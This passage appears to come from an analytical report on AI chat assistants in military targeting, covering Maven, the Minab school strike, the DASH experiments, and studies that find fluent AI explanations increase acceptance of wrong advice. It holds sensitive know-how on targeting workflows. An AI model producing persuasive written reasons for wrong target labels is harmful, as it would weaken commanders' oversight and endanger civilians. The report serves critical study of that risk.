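These accounts don't indicate that the chatbot was part of a targeting interface. But the same thing could happen to a paragraph from a targeting interface, since the user in Palantir's demonstration sent the assistant's suggestions to a commander. The analyst who asked the question knows that a model wrote the answer and can ask it for sources, but a commander who gets the text in a report may not know that a model wrote it or what the analyst asked.

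### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. O'Connor (2026) noted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Much of what is known about the data and the software therefore comes from unnamed officials.

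The data on the school was badly out of date, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The investigation drew on satellite images and on officials involved in the Pentagon's review. The school had once been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. But walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows playground markings. An analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who put together the strike never received those remarks.

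Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The company has since added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies.

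The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a somewhat different account from CNN's sources. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one program and planners made their final choices in another. In that case, the warnings also needed to appear on the screen where people approved the target. The public accounts do not establish that this happened.

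They also don't establish that a language model had any part in choosing the school. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same view from former military officials and others. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called AI's role unclear, but also said the school had been on an AI-generated target list. The later officials complained about how much Maven's users trusted it, which is compatible with a human error in the database.

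Minab is weak evidence against chat interfaces in particular, because a map symbol or a score would have hidden the record's age just as well as a paragraph. A chat assistant might even have helped, since the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. But the assistant would have needed access to those sources and an instruction, from a user or in its standing instructions, to check what the building was now.

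## The claim that prose improves commanders' understanding

Supporters of chat interfaces can argue that a commander who reads a model's paragraph understands the situation better than one who works only from symbols and scores, even though the paragraph, like any summary, leaves things out. Commanders have more data than they can inspect. Prose can link events through cause and intent, which maps and scores cannot do. People grasp a connected account more easily than separate facts, and a commander with a better grasp of the situation makes better judgements.

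Each step is plausible, but some have much better support than others. Most of the numbers that officials and vendors cite measure speed or staffing, which may have little to do with understanding.

### Too much data to inspect

Military analysts do have more data than they can review. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that staff once spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. His estimate is from memory rather than a time study, but spending even a much smaller share of their time on collection would have been a serious waste.

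These figures show that commanders need a filter, but it need not be prose. Computer vision can search Maxar's images, and linked databases can save the time that Cukor's staff spent collecting information. Prose could help when a headquarters still has to combine hundreds of detections and reports. It helps less with a single aircraft. The officer judging track 4127 has about a dozen facts to consider and is missing an important one, the pilot's report of a broken transponder.

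A filter also limits what a commander can think about. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that an AI agent influences decisions when it chooses which sources to query, because the commander reasons from whatever it finds. Human staff have the same influence, though a commander can learn a staff officer's habits over months of working together.

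### Cause and intent

Maps and scores are poor at showing causes. A map could show track 4127 outside its air route and a storm on the route, but it takes words to suggest that the pilot left the route because of the storm. An officer who reads that suggestion can check it, for example by seeing whether other aircraft turned at the same place.

The Navy's TADMUS display already did some of this in the 1990s by listing assumptions as short phrases. The need to show causes is therefore an argument for words, but not for full paragraphs. The best argument for paragraphs is that a sentence can show how several facts depend on one another. It can trace the silent transponder and the navigation error to one electrical fault, whereas a list of separate assumptions makes the innocent explanation seem to require two unrelated failures at once.

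Intent is harder because no sensor detects it. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can help analysts interpret what an adversary intends, according to CSIS. Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser quoted in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026), was more sceptical. He praised automated target recognition but said that automated analysis "doesn't exist today", although AI can speed up research and searches. Neither man cited a test. Damchik was also talking about replacing human analysis, so even if he is right, a model's paragraph could still help an analyst think.

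A model can write "because" even when its data don't support a causal link. The sentence about the storm would read just as smoothly if the storm had formed after the aircraft turned.

### From a connected account to a better decision

Connected accounts may help partly because people can keep only a few separate items in mind. An officer who remembers "airliner with an electrical fault, avoiding a storm" can use that account to reconstruct the aircraft's silence and odd course. This would matter most in the minority of cases where, as on the Aegis cruisers, officers have to build a story because the facts do not fit together. The small 1989 experiment with Air Force targeting specialists offers only slight support, because its written summary explained the software and not the enemy.

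A good story can also make people too confident, as the research on jurors suggests. Each claim added to a story gives it another way to be wrong. Suppose there is a 72% chance that track 4127 is hostile. If it is, suppose there is an 80% chance that the pilot is silent on purpose, and if both are true, a 50% chance that the aircraft carries a weapon it can release from 14,000 feet. The chance that the whole story is true is

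0.72 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.29.

The story explains the facts better than the bare label does, but it is much less likely to be true. An officer could understand it perfectly and still trust it too much.

The best argument that better understanding leads to better decisions is that reasons help people respond to new information. An officer who has read that the missing IFF reply is a main part of the case knows what to discount on learning that the transponder is broken, while an officer who has only the score must guess. But this works only if the officer judges the evidence afresh, or if the written reasons match what the classifier relied on.

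### Users without training

A simpler advantage of chat is that people who never learned the older tools can use it. A logistics officer or a visiting commander may not know the map's filters or what a dashed frame means, but can type "Which of these sites have we checked this year?" Maven has too many users for all of them to be trained analysts. It had more than 20,000 in May 2025, and CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 in 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

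DefenseScoop reports that an intelligence battalion in the Army's 82nd Airborne Division has gone beyond asking questions and built its own AI tools in Maven, for jobs such as pulling together personnel and equipment records. Its leaders say the tools reduce staff work. These jobs are office tasks, and someone can usually correct a mistake the next day.

I find access the most convincing part of the case for prose, but the people who gain most from a written answer are often the least able to check it. An experienced analyst might notice that a paragraph about an air route gives no chart date, while a newcomer may not know that routes move.

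### Four meanings of "understanding"

People who say that AI improves understanding may mean any of four things, and a system can improve one without improving the others.

| Meaning | How to measure it | Possible result for track 4127 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quicker access | Time from a question to the right record | The officer finds the air-route chart in three seconds but does not notice that it is 14 months old |
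| Faster decisions | Time from first detection to approval or rejection | The officer accepts "hostile" in 20 seconds instead of 90, without asking about the transponder |
| Feeling informed | Ratings of clarity, confidence or trust | The officer rates the paragraph six out of seven for clarity, unaware that the radar reading is missing |
| Measured comprehension | Questions with known answers, asked after the screen goes blank | The officer can name the facts that count against an attack and say what news would change the label |

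Only the fourth tests the claim that prose helps commanders understand. The first three are still worth having, since an officer who finds a chart sooner has more time to think, and one who distrusts every screen will get little from them.

Understanding is also the hardest outcome to measure. Software records times automatically and a questionnaire takes minutes, but a comprehension test needs a scenario in which the experimenters know the truth, and a pause at the right moment to ask about it. The TADMUS trial came close to this by asking which contacts mattered most.

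### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known figures in the defence debate come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps had about 20 people in its targeting cell, compared with more than 2,000 staff for the earlier cell.

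Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The comparison does not define "performance", so the two cells may have matched on targets per hour, accuracy or something else. Probasco considered details of a system in use unsuitable for publication, so better figures may exist but remain secret.

The two headcounts may also cover different groups. The 20 people were the cell itself, whereas the 2,000 seem to include the Iraq cell's outside support staff. The smaller number leaves out the engineers at the 21 or more companies that worked on the software. The corps was also shooting at simulated or practice targets, while the Iraq cell was fighting a war. A large reduction in staff is still believable, because soldiers had previously moved data and requests between systems by hand.

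The staff savings probably did not come from prose. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date them to 2022. In November 2024, three months after Probasco's paper came out, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks. The version of Maven that Probasco describes used computer vision to highlight possible targets and other software to pass requests up the chain of command.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for the claim that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. But Probasco compared numbers of staff, not time, and the factor of 100 is the ratio of 2,000 people to 20.

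Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. If 20 people split that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That might be enough to assess an obvious tank in an empty field, but not a building whose file is old.

### A fivefold gain in speed

CSIS cites a figure from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, in which an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed. Computer vision had already produced a tenfold increase. CSIS doesn't say how long targeting took before or after the fivefold increase, and it doesn't describe a test.

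GZERO Media (2026) reports a similar figure from Manson, that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. The matching ratio suggests that both figures come from the same estimate, so they should not count as two pieces of evidence. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explained that the language models speed up the steps towards a decision but do not find the targets.

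Higher output can leave less time for checking. Suppose 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift. At 1,000 targets a day, that leaves about 14 minutes of one person's time per target, and at 5,000 it leaves about three. If the model saves reviewers about 11 minutes of typing and searching per target, they have as much time for checking as before; otherwise they are checking less. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities.

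Manson also described an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is one man's experience. Critics can point out that he stopped checking, while supporters of prose can reply that he lacked written reasons.

CSIS nevertheless states that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It says this after describing how people can validate the labels that AI attaches to objects, but it cites no comparison of decisions made with and without Maven. The inference is reasonable up to a point, because a team that spends less time copying data could spend more time checking it. Whether teams do so depends on their orders and workload. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also offered a judgement rather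 than a measurement when they warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Other claims are even vaguer. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command wrote that AI tools can cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but he didn't name the processes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that this number "doesn't have to be because of AI". The supply of aircraft and missiles and the number of targets staff had prepared before the war would also affect it.

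In documentation quoted by CSIS, Palantir promises users "real-time understanding" from a shared live view of the battlefield. "Understanding" here seems to mean access to current data. Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises that AI agents will cut planning time by 36%. It does not identify the staff, plans or earlier method that the company used for comparison.

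### The Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has published more detail than most. In 2025 it ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software teams had about two weeks to build planning tools. The tools and human staff then produced courses of action, such as ways to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports the results of the second experiment, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account, reports those of the third.

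| Experiment | Human staff | AI tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 2 | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds, not all of them workable |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, with 97% of plans viable for the best tools |

The speed gain is too large to doubt, although the reports give different figures for the number of plans. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports 30 times as many options as human-only teams produced, while the other count, ten plans against three, is a little over three times as many. The reports may have counted over different periods.

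The quality figures from DASH 3 need more care because the Air Force compared typical human performance with the best of the tools built by seven teams. Picking the best tool after seeing the results tends to overstate its quality. If all seven tools really produced viable plans 80% of the time and judges marked ten plans from each, there would be a 55% chance that at least one tool got a perfect score by luck. Henley does not say how many plans were marked, so nobody can work out how much luck contributed. Luck probably does not explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, but the average across all the tools would be a fairer comparison.

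The errors in DASH 2 are more useful for judging prose. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. An officer would need to understand a plan well to catch one. Experimenters could test comprehension by planting such errors in written plans and in tables, then counting how many the officers found. The published DASH results show only how good the plans were, and a tool can produce an excellent plan that its user does not understand.

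The reports do include signs of the third kind of "understanding", feeling informed. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she began DASH 3 as a sceptic and came to trust the tools, although some outputs were only "about 80% solutions". Her trust may have been well placed, since she treated those outputs as a starting point, but it would also have grown if the tools had been persuasive and wrong.

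Better data may exist. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, researchers from its human-performance wing recorded the operators' performance, workload and interaction with the tools in DASH 2. Those records might show whether officers could explain the plans they chose.

A larger experiment followed in May 2026. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports that the experiment's director said early trends showed faster decisions and the potential for more viable options, though analysis was still under way. In July the Air Force had teams build tools that recommend actions against targets, according to its article *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. That task is closer to what a targeting interface does, so a comprehension test there would be especially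 valuable.

### Studies with cadets and image analysts

Kahn and colleagues come closer to testing the user's own judgement. In May 2025 they gave 236 West Point cadets an imaginary target-identification task. Each cadet made a choice, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were better than 702 members of the public in nine countries at judging when to rely on the algorithm and when to ignore it.

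That is encouraging, because these cadets will become Army officers. The researchers suggest that military training and lessons about AI may explain the result, but they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Those who did volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and the online survey had a median length of 12 minutes. The experiment compared sources of advice and did not test paragraphs against scores. A cadet can also be right to change an answer without understanding the situation better.

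*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) reports a pilot study with the Brazilian Air Force of a language model that looks up passages in military manuals. Four image analysts and the model answered ten multiple-choice questions on the basics of identifying electronic equipment such as radars. Three analysts got all ten right and one got eight, and the four took 26.5 minutes on average. The model got eight right in 7.1 minutes. Its score equals that of the lowest-scoring analyst, although the paper describes it as matching the human score.

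The model achieved that time by giving only the letter of each answer. When it also had to write two to four lines of justification, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst's 15. Much of the delay came from running it on a modest laptop, and better hardware would shorten it. Still, only the version with reasons is relevant to the case for prose, and that version lost most of the speed advantage.

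Writing reasons may also have made a smaller model less accurate. It answered seven of ten questions correctly when it gave only letters and five when it had to justify them. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in the justification led the model to a wrong final answer. A difference of two questions is weak evidence, and the researchers also changed a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words. The two larger models scored eight either way. All three are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the result is mainly a reason to test whether a targeting model gives the same recommendation with and without a written justification.

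None of these studies measures whether officers understand a situation better after reading a model's prose. Prose may still help, and Army, NATO or classified trials may have tested for this. The Brazilian analysts had not yet used the assistant. In the next phase they are to write a target report with its help, then rate their workload, their trust in the assistant, its usability and whether they would adopt it. Those ratings will measure the analysts' opinions of the tool rather than their understanding, which researchers could test by asking them to explain each identification and find a few planted errors.

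## Experiments comparing chat with dashboards

Researchers outside the military have given one group of people evidence through a chat window and another group the same evidence through a dashboard, then compared their decisions. The defence studies lack this kind of comparison. In the most informative of these experiments, people who chatted with a language model were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who used a dashboard. In another, chat helped factory managers answer simple questions faster. These results are compatible because the first chat was used to explain a recommendation and the second to look up facts.

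### Measuring when reliance is justified

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments and describe a method that reveals more than a count of how often people agree with a machine. A person first judges a case alone, then sees the machine's advice, then gives a final answer. Researchers can then pick out the cases where either the person or the machine started out right, but not both. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for these cases in 2023:

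justified self-reliance = (times the person kept a right answer against wrong advice) / (times the person began right and the machine was wrong)

justified machine reliance = (times the person switched from a wrong answer to right advice) / (times the person began wrong and the machine was right).

The papers call these "relative self-reliance" and "relative AI reliance". If track 4127 is an airliner, an officer who first identifies it correctly and keeps that answer after the software labels it "hostile" raises the first measure. Someone who always adopts the software's answer scores 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, someone who never does scores the reverse, and someone who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both.

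### How people handled wrong advice

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI means "explainable AI"), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants saw 11 facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history. They first decided on their own, then saw the prediction of a classifier that was right about seven of the ten applicants, and could change their decision.

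One group saw only the verdict. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including a ranking of the facts that influenced the verdict most and the smallest change that would reverse it. Three more groups got the same explanations through chat. Two of these picked questions from menus, and one of those menu chats also directed people back to the facts they had first relied on. The last group typed freely to an assistant built on GPT-4.

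He and colleagues report how often people were right and how often they agreed with the machine. Those two averages are enough to work out how often people accepted wrong advice. If *a* is the share of final decisions that agreed with the machine and *c* is the share that were right, then the share of all cases in which people rejected wrong advice is

(1 − a + c − 0.7) / 2,

where 0.7 is the machine's own accuracy. For the dashboard group this gives (0.14 + 0.65 − 0.7) / 2 = 0.045. The machine was wrong in 30% of cases, so these people rejected about 15% of its wrong advice and accepted 85%.

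| Group | Final decisions right | Justified self-reliance | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | 62% | 0.57 | 70% | 76% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 0.29 | 85% | 86% |
| Menu chat | 67% | 0.23 | 87% | 90% |
| Menu chat with steering | 64% | 0.26 | 85% | 85% |
| Language-model chat | 63% | 0.11 | 93% | 87% |

Explanations in every format made people agree with the machine more often, but barely helped them tell good advice from bad. People with the dashboard accepted wrong advice about as often as right advice. No group matched the 70% that the machine achieved alone.

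Justified self-reliance was significantly lower with the language-model chat than with the dashboard. The menu chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard, so the conversational format may matter less than letting a model write the explanations freely. But the experiment also found no clear difference between the language-model chat and the menu chats. Differences in overall accuracy were not significant (p = 0.059).

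There are two reasons for caution about the language-model result. The machine made only three mistakes, so each person's self-reliance score depends on three cases at most. This group was also a follow-up that He and colleagues added outside their preregistered plan.

### A second study with the same figures

A study of drone security seems to confirm the result in a setting closer to targeting. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some background in AI to check 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The software's verdict was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six. Participants saw the verdict alone, a dashboard, or a chat assistant built on the language model Llama 3.1.

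The reported justified self-reliance was 0.57 with no explanation, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with chat. Accuracy was 0.62, 0.74 and 0.71, respectively. If these figures are reliable, chat users were almost as accurate as dashboard users but far less likely to stick with a correct answer.

However, the three self-reliance figures are identical to those from the loan experiment. The paper's table of reliance and accuracy results contains 35 averages, standard deviations and test statistics, and 33 of them match those for the loan experiment's verdict-only, dashboard and language-model groups to the last digit. The other two are the accuracy averages for the dashboard and chat. Different people doing a different task would not produce such a match.

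The test statistics also fit the loan experiment better. Both papers report a value of 38.26 for the differences in self-reliance, using a test whose statistic increases with sample size. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations gives about 38 for the loan experiment's 306 people, but about 10 for 57 people. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain the overlap. Unless they can, their table should not count as independent evidence, and the two accuracy figures that differ are also hard to rely on.

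The researchers tested only whether there was any difference among the three groups, and did not compare the dashboard directly with chat. They also deliberately made the software's stated confidence unrelated to its correctness, so some wrong verdicts came with high confidence and some right ones with low confidence. This forced participants to study the explanations, but it also made the confidence score useless. Even with sound data, the experiment couldn't show how chat compares with a dashboard that has a well-calibrated confidence score.

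### The feeling of understanding

He and colleagues found no significant difference between the dashboard and the menu chats in people's ratings of their own understanding, and they concluded that their hypothesis had failed. Their results therefore don't support the claim in their abstract that chat gave people a better understanding of the system than the dashboard did.

The language-model group scored significantly worse than the dashboard group and both menu-chat groups on the only objective measure. Participants named the three facts that had mattered most to their decision, and these were compared with the facts that had most influenced the machine. This is only an indirect test, since people were describing their own decisions and could know which facts had influenced the machine but give more weight to others.

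He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. A fluent explanation could produce this illusion because each sentence is easy to follow, and readers may mistake that ease for understanding the reasoning. An officer who has read the paragraph about track 4127 could probably repeat its points but might not know whether the label would change if the aircraft answered IFF.

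The idea is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. People who gave higher ratings for understanding, trust and the usefulness of the explanations also tended to over-rely more. That could reflect temperament, because a general tendency to trust machines predicted trust and reliance. The language-model group expressed slightly less trust than the dashboard group, though not significantly so, but followed wrong advice more often. Tiredness could also explain this, since their sessions averaged 62 minutes, against 34 with the dashboard.

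In a better test, officers would predict the software's label for slightly altered tracks and say how sure they are. High confidence in poor predictions would be good evidence of the illusion. Asking officers whether they trust the chat would not be enough, because people can trust a tool without understanding it.

### Looking up facts

The best evidence for chat comes from a manufacturing study. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries either a dashboard or a GPT-4o chatbot, both connected to the same simulated factory records. The managers completed three increasingly difficult tasks. The first was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the later ones required combining more figures.

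On the easiest task, chat users took 81 seconds on average and dashboard users 118. Chat users also scored higher, 93% against 86%, although that gap was reliable in only some of the paper's analyses. On the hardest task, dashboard users did slightly better, scoring 50% against 47% and taking 339 seconds against 380, but these differences could be chance. Managers found chat less mentally demanding throughout, though its advantage shrank by more than half between the first task and the last.

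The researchers suggest that a dashboard keeps many figures in view at once, while chat users have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. Practice may also explain part of the change. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so dashboard users had to learn an unfamiliar screen during the easiest one. A trained watch officer already knows the screen, so chat might have no early advantage.

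Copying and pasting may also have helped, though watch officers are not given questions ready to paste. Of the 64 chat users, 29 pasted in at least part of a task's wording, and they finished about a minute faster on average than the rest.

After each task, Figliè and colleagues asked the managers whether they would make a decision based solely on what the interface had given them. Chat and dashboard users gave similar answers. When the question allowed for checking with another analytical tool, chat users were more willing than dashboard users to rely on their interface (p = 0.009). That is sensible, since chat shows less of its evidence. But these were stated intentions. The experiment did not present deliberately wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether the managers would have checked them.

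People in a smaller study made the same distinction between convenience and confidence. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, had 20 people, mostly computer science students, use both chat and a dashboard. Fifteen said they would choose chat when speed is important, and three would choose the dashboard. When they need to be confident, 18 would choose the dashboard and none would choose chat alone.

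One participant liked the chatbot because "you don't even need to think about it". Others distrusted its answers and repeated questions to see whether the replies changed. Repeating a question can show that an answer is a guess, but not that a record is missing. An officer could ask about track 4127 three times and get the same answer each time, because the report of the broken transponder is in a system the chatbot cannot search.

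The company Zerynth provided the dashboard for the smaller factory study and cloud computing for the larger one, and one of the larger study's authors holds a senior position there. The researchers say the sponsors had no role in the larger study's design or analysis.

### Showing confidence instead of reasons

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared written reasons with other ways of supporting a recommendation. They asked 108 people without medical expertise which of two photographed meals was better for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, participants chose first alone, then after seeing an AI's suggestion, and again after seeing one of six displays. These included a short written reason, a picture with the foods labelled, and a confidence display, which showed the AI's confidence and the participant's estimated chance of being right as percentages.

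Even before the extra displays appeared, wrong suggestions from the AI often misled participants. In the 203 cases where the AI was wrong and participants had started with the right answer, they switched to the wrong one 94 times (46%).

In the same data, the AI was wrong in 486 cases, and in 283 of them (58%) the participant had started out wrong as well. The two measures of justified reliance exclude these 283 cases because there was no disagreement to resolve. The omission matters in targeting, where an officer who already suspects an attack may get false confirmation from the software.

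The confidence display improved accuracy (p = 0.004) and made people more likely to follow right suggestions and reject wrong ones. Chen and colleagues contradict themselves about the other two displays. In one part of their results, they report a significant improvement from pictures (p = 0.018) and none from written reasons, but in the abstract and discussion they report the opposite. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether written reasons help more than pictures.

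The confidence result is clearer but still tentative. The researchers compared each group of 18 people with its own earlier answers, so they did not show that confidence levels work better than text. Participants may also have done better because they were seeing the same meals for a third time. The instructions for estimating each participant's chance of being right included the correct answer, which could have influenced the percentage on the screen. Earlier research by Nizri and colleagues adds to the doubt, since people in that study followed calibrated scores no more closely than uncalibrated ones.

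### The results side by side

| Study | Task | People | Understanding | Accuracy | Reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues | Ten loan decisions | 306 recruited online | No gain from menu chat; language-model chat worst on the objective measure | Dashboard 65%, language-model chat 63%; could be chance | Justified self-reliance 0.29 with dashboard, 0.11 with language-model chat |
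| Nguyen and colleagues | 20 drone security alerts | 57 with AI experience | Self-ratings nearly equal | Dashboard 74%, chat 71%; no direct test | Same figures as the loan experiment, so not independent |
| Figliè and colleagues, larger study | Three factory-data tasks | 134 managers | Not tested | Chat ahead on the easiest task, about equal on the hardest | More willing to rely on chat if they could check with another tool |
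| Figliè and colleagues, smaller study | Four factory-data tasks | 20, mostly students | Not tested | Chat clearly better on one task of four | 18 prefer the dashboard when they need confidence |
| Chen and colleagues | 20 meal choices | 108 without medical expertise | Self-ratings only | Better after the confidence display; unclear for text | Better after the confidence display; no reliable change for text |

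### From loan decisions to a warship

None of the participants in these experiments was defending a ship. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices, and about half of the papers acknowledged this as a limitation. Officers know their subject better than members of the public know lending, and the West Point cadets tested by Kahn and colleagues were better than the public at judging when to rely on an algorithm. Officers might therefore reject more of the wrong advice than the language-model group, which rejected 7%.

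Other differences could make officers more vulnerable. In the loan and meal experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. Watch officers often see a red symbol first, so they have no earlier judgement to defend. The loan software was also wrong three times in ten, which gave people some reason to stay alert. Software that makes one serious mistake a month would give a crew little practice at catching mistakes.

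An officer can also get information that the loan participants could not. Their chat explained how a classifier had used 11 facts already on the screen, whereas a military assistant might find a new fact, such as the transponder report, or suggest a radio call that would settle the question. Either could be far more useful than an explanation of the classifier, if the officer has time to act on it.

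The models in these experiments are also old by late 2026. Newer ones should make fewer mistakes looking up data, which strengthens the case for chat as a search tool. But they may also write more persuasive arguments for a wrong label, and none of these experiments shows which effect would matter more.

The finding most likely to carry over to military targeting is that explanations make people agree with the machine more, even when it is wrong. This happened with the dashboard and with all three kinds of chat. There is much weaker evidence that the effect is worse with language-model chat than with a dashboard, because it comes from one group in one experiment. Chat's advantage for simple questions probably applies to planning staff, who have time to check an answer elsewhere, but it is less relevant to a watch officer with seven minutes and a familiar screen.

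A navy could test the main risk in a simulator by having officers label each track before they see the machine's recommendation. Instructors would then know how often an officer gave up a correct judgement because of the machine. They should also count cases where both were wrong, which the usual measures leave out.

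## Probability words in intelligence reports and language-model answers

The invented paragraph about track 4127 ends with the judgement that an innocent explanation is "unlikely". To use that judgement, an officer has to turn the word back into a probability, which may differ from the one the writer had in mind. Intelligence agencies have struggled with this problem since the 1950s.

### Kent's odds table

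In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalled in his 1960s essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

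Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give the words fixed meanings. Their first table attached odds to 11 phrases, but they dropped it because the evidence in a typical report could not support such fine distinctions. Their second table had five steps, each with a margin. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They also wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose chances nobody could estimate, and to ban modified forms such as "serious possibility".

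Some of Kent's colleagues thought that writing about uncertain matters could convey only a general impression. Kent called them "poets", but conceded that they had one strong argument, which was that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Wark's CIA survey from the same period, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, gives each side some support. It found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

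### Track 4127 on the official scales

According to *Words or numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021), agencies set rules for expressing probability after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 Iraq war, and nearly all chose fixed lists of words with numerical ranges. The US list is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The British list, the Probability Yardstick, is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British analysts.

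| Kent | ODNI | PHIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% |
| No term | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
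| No term | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% |

If the classifier is well calibrated, track 4127's score of 0.72 makes it "likely" to be hostile on both current scales. The 0.28 probability that it is not hostile is "unlikely" on both, so the last word of the invented paragraph follows the official rules.

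Even a reader who has memorised the US list can tell only that "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, or odds between about 1.2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If a commander's threshold for firing is 0.75, contacts at 0.72 and 0.78 fall on opposite sides of it, but both are "likely". The British band for "likely" stops at about 75%, which matches this threshold, but a score of 0.77 falls in the gap between "likely" and "highly likely", so someone has to round it.

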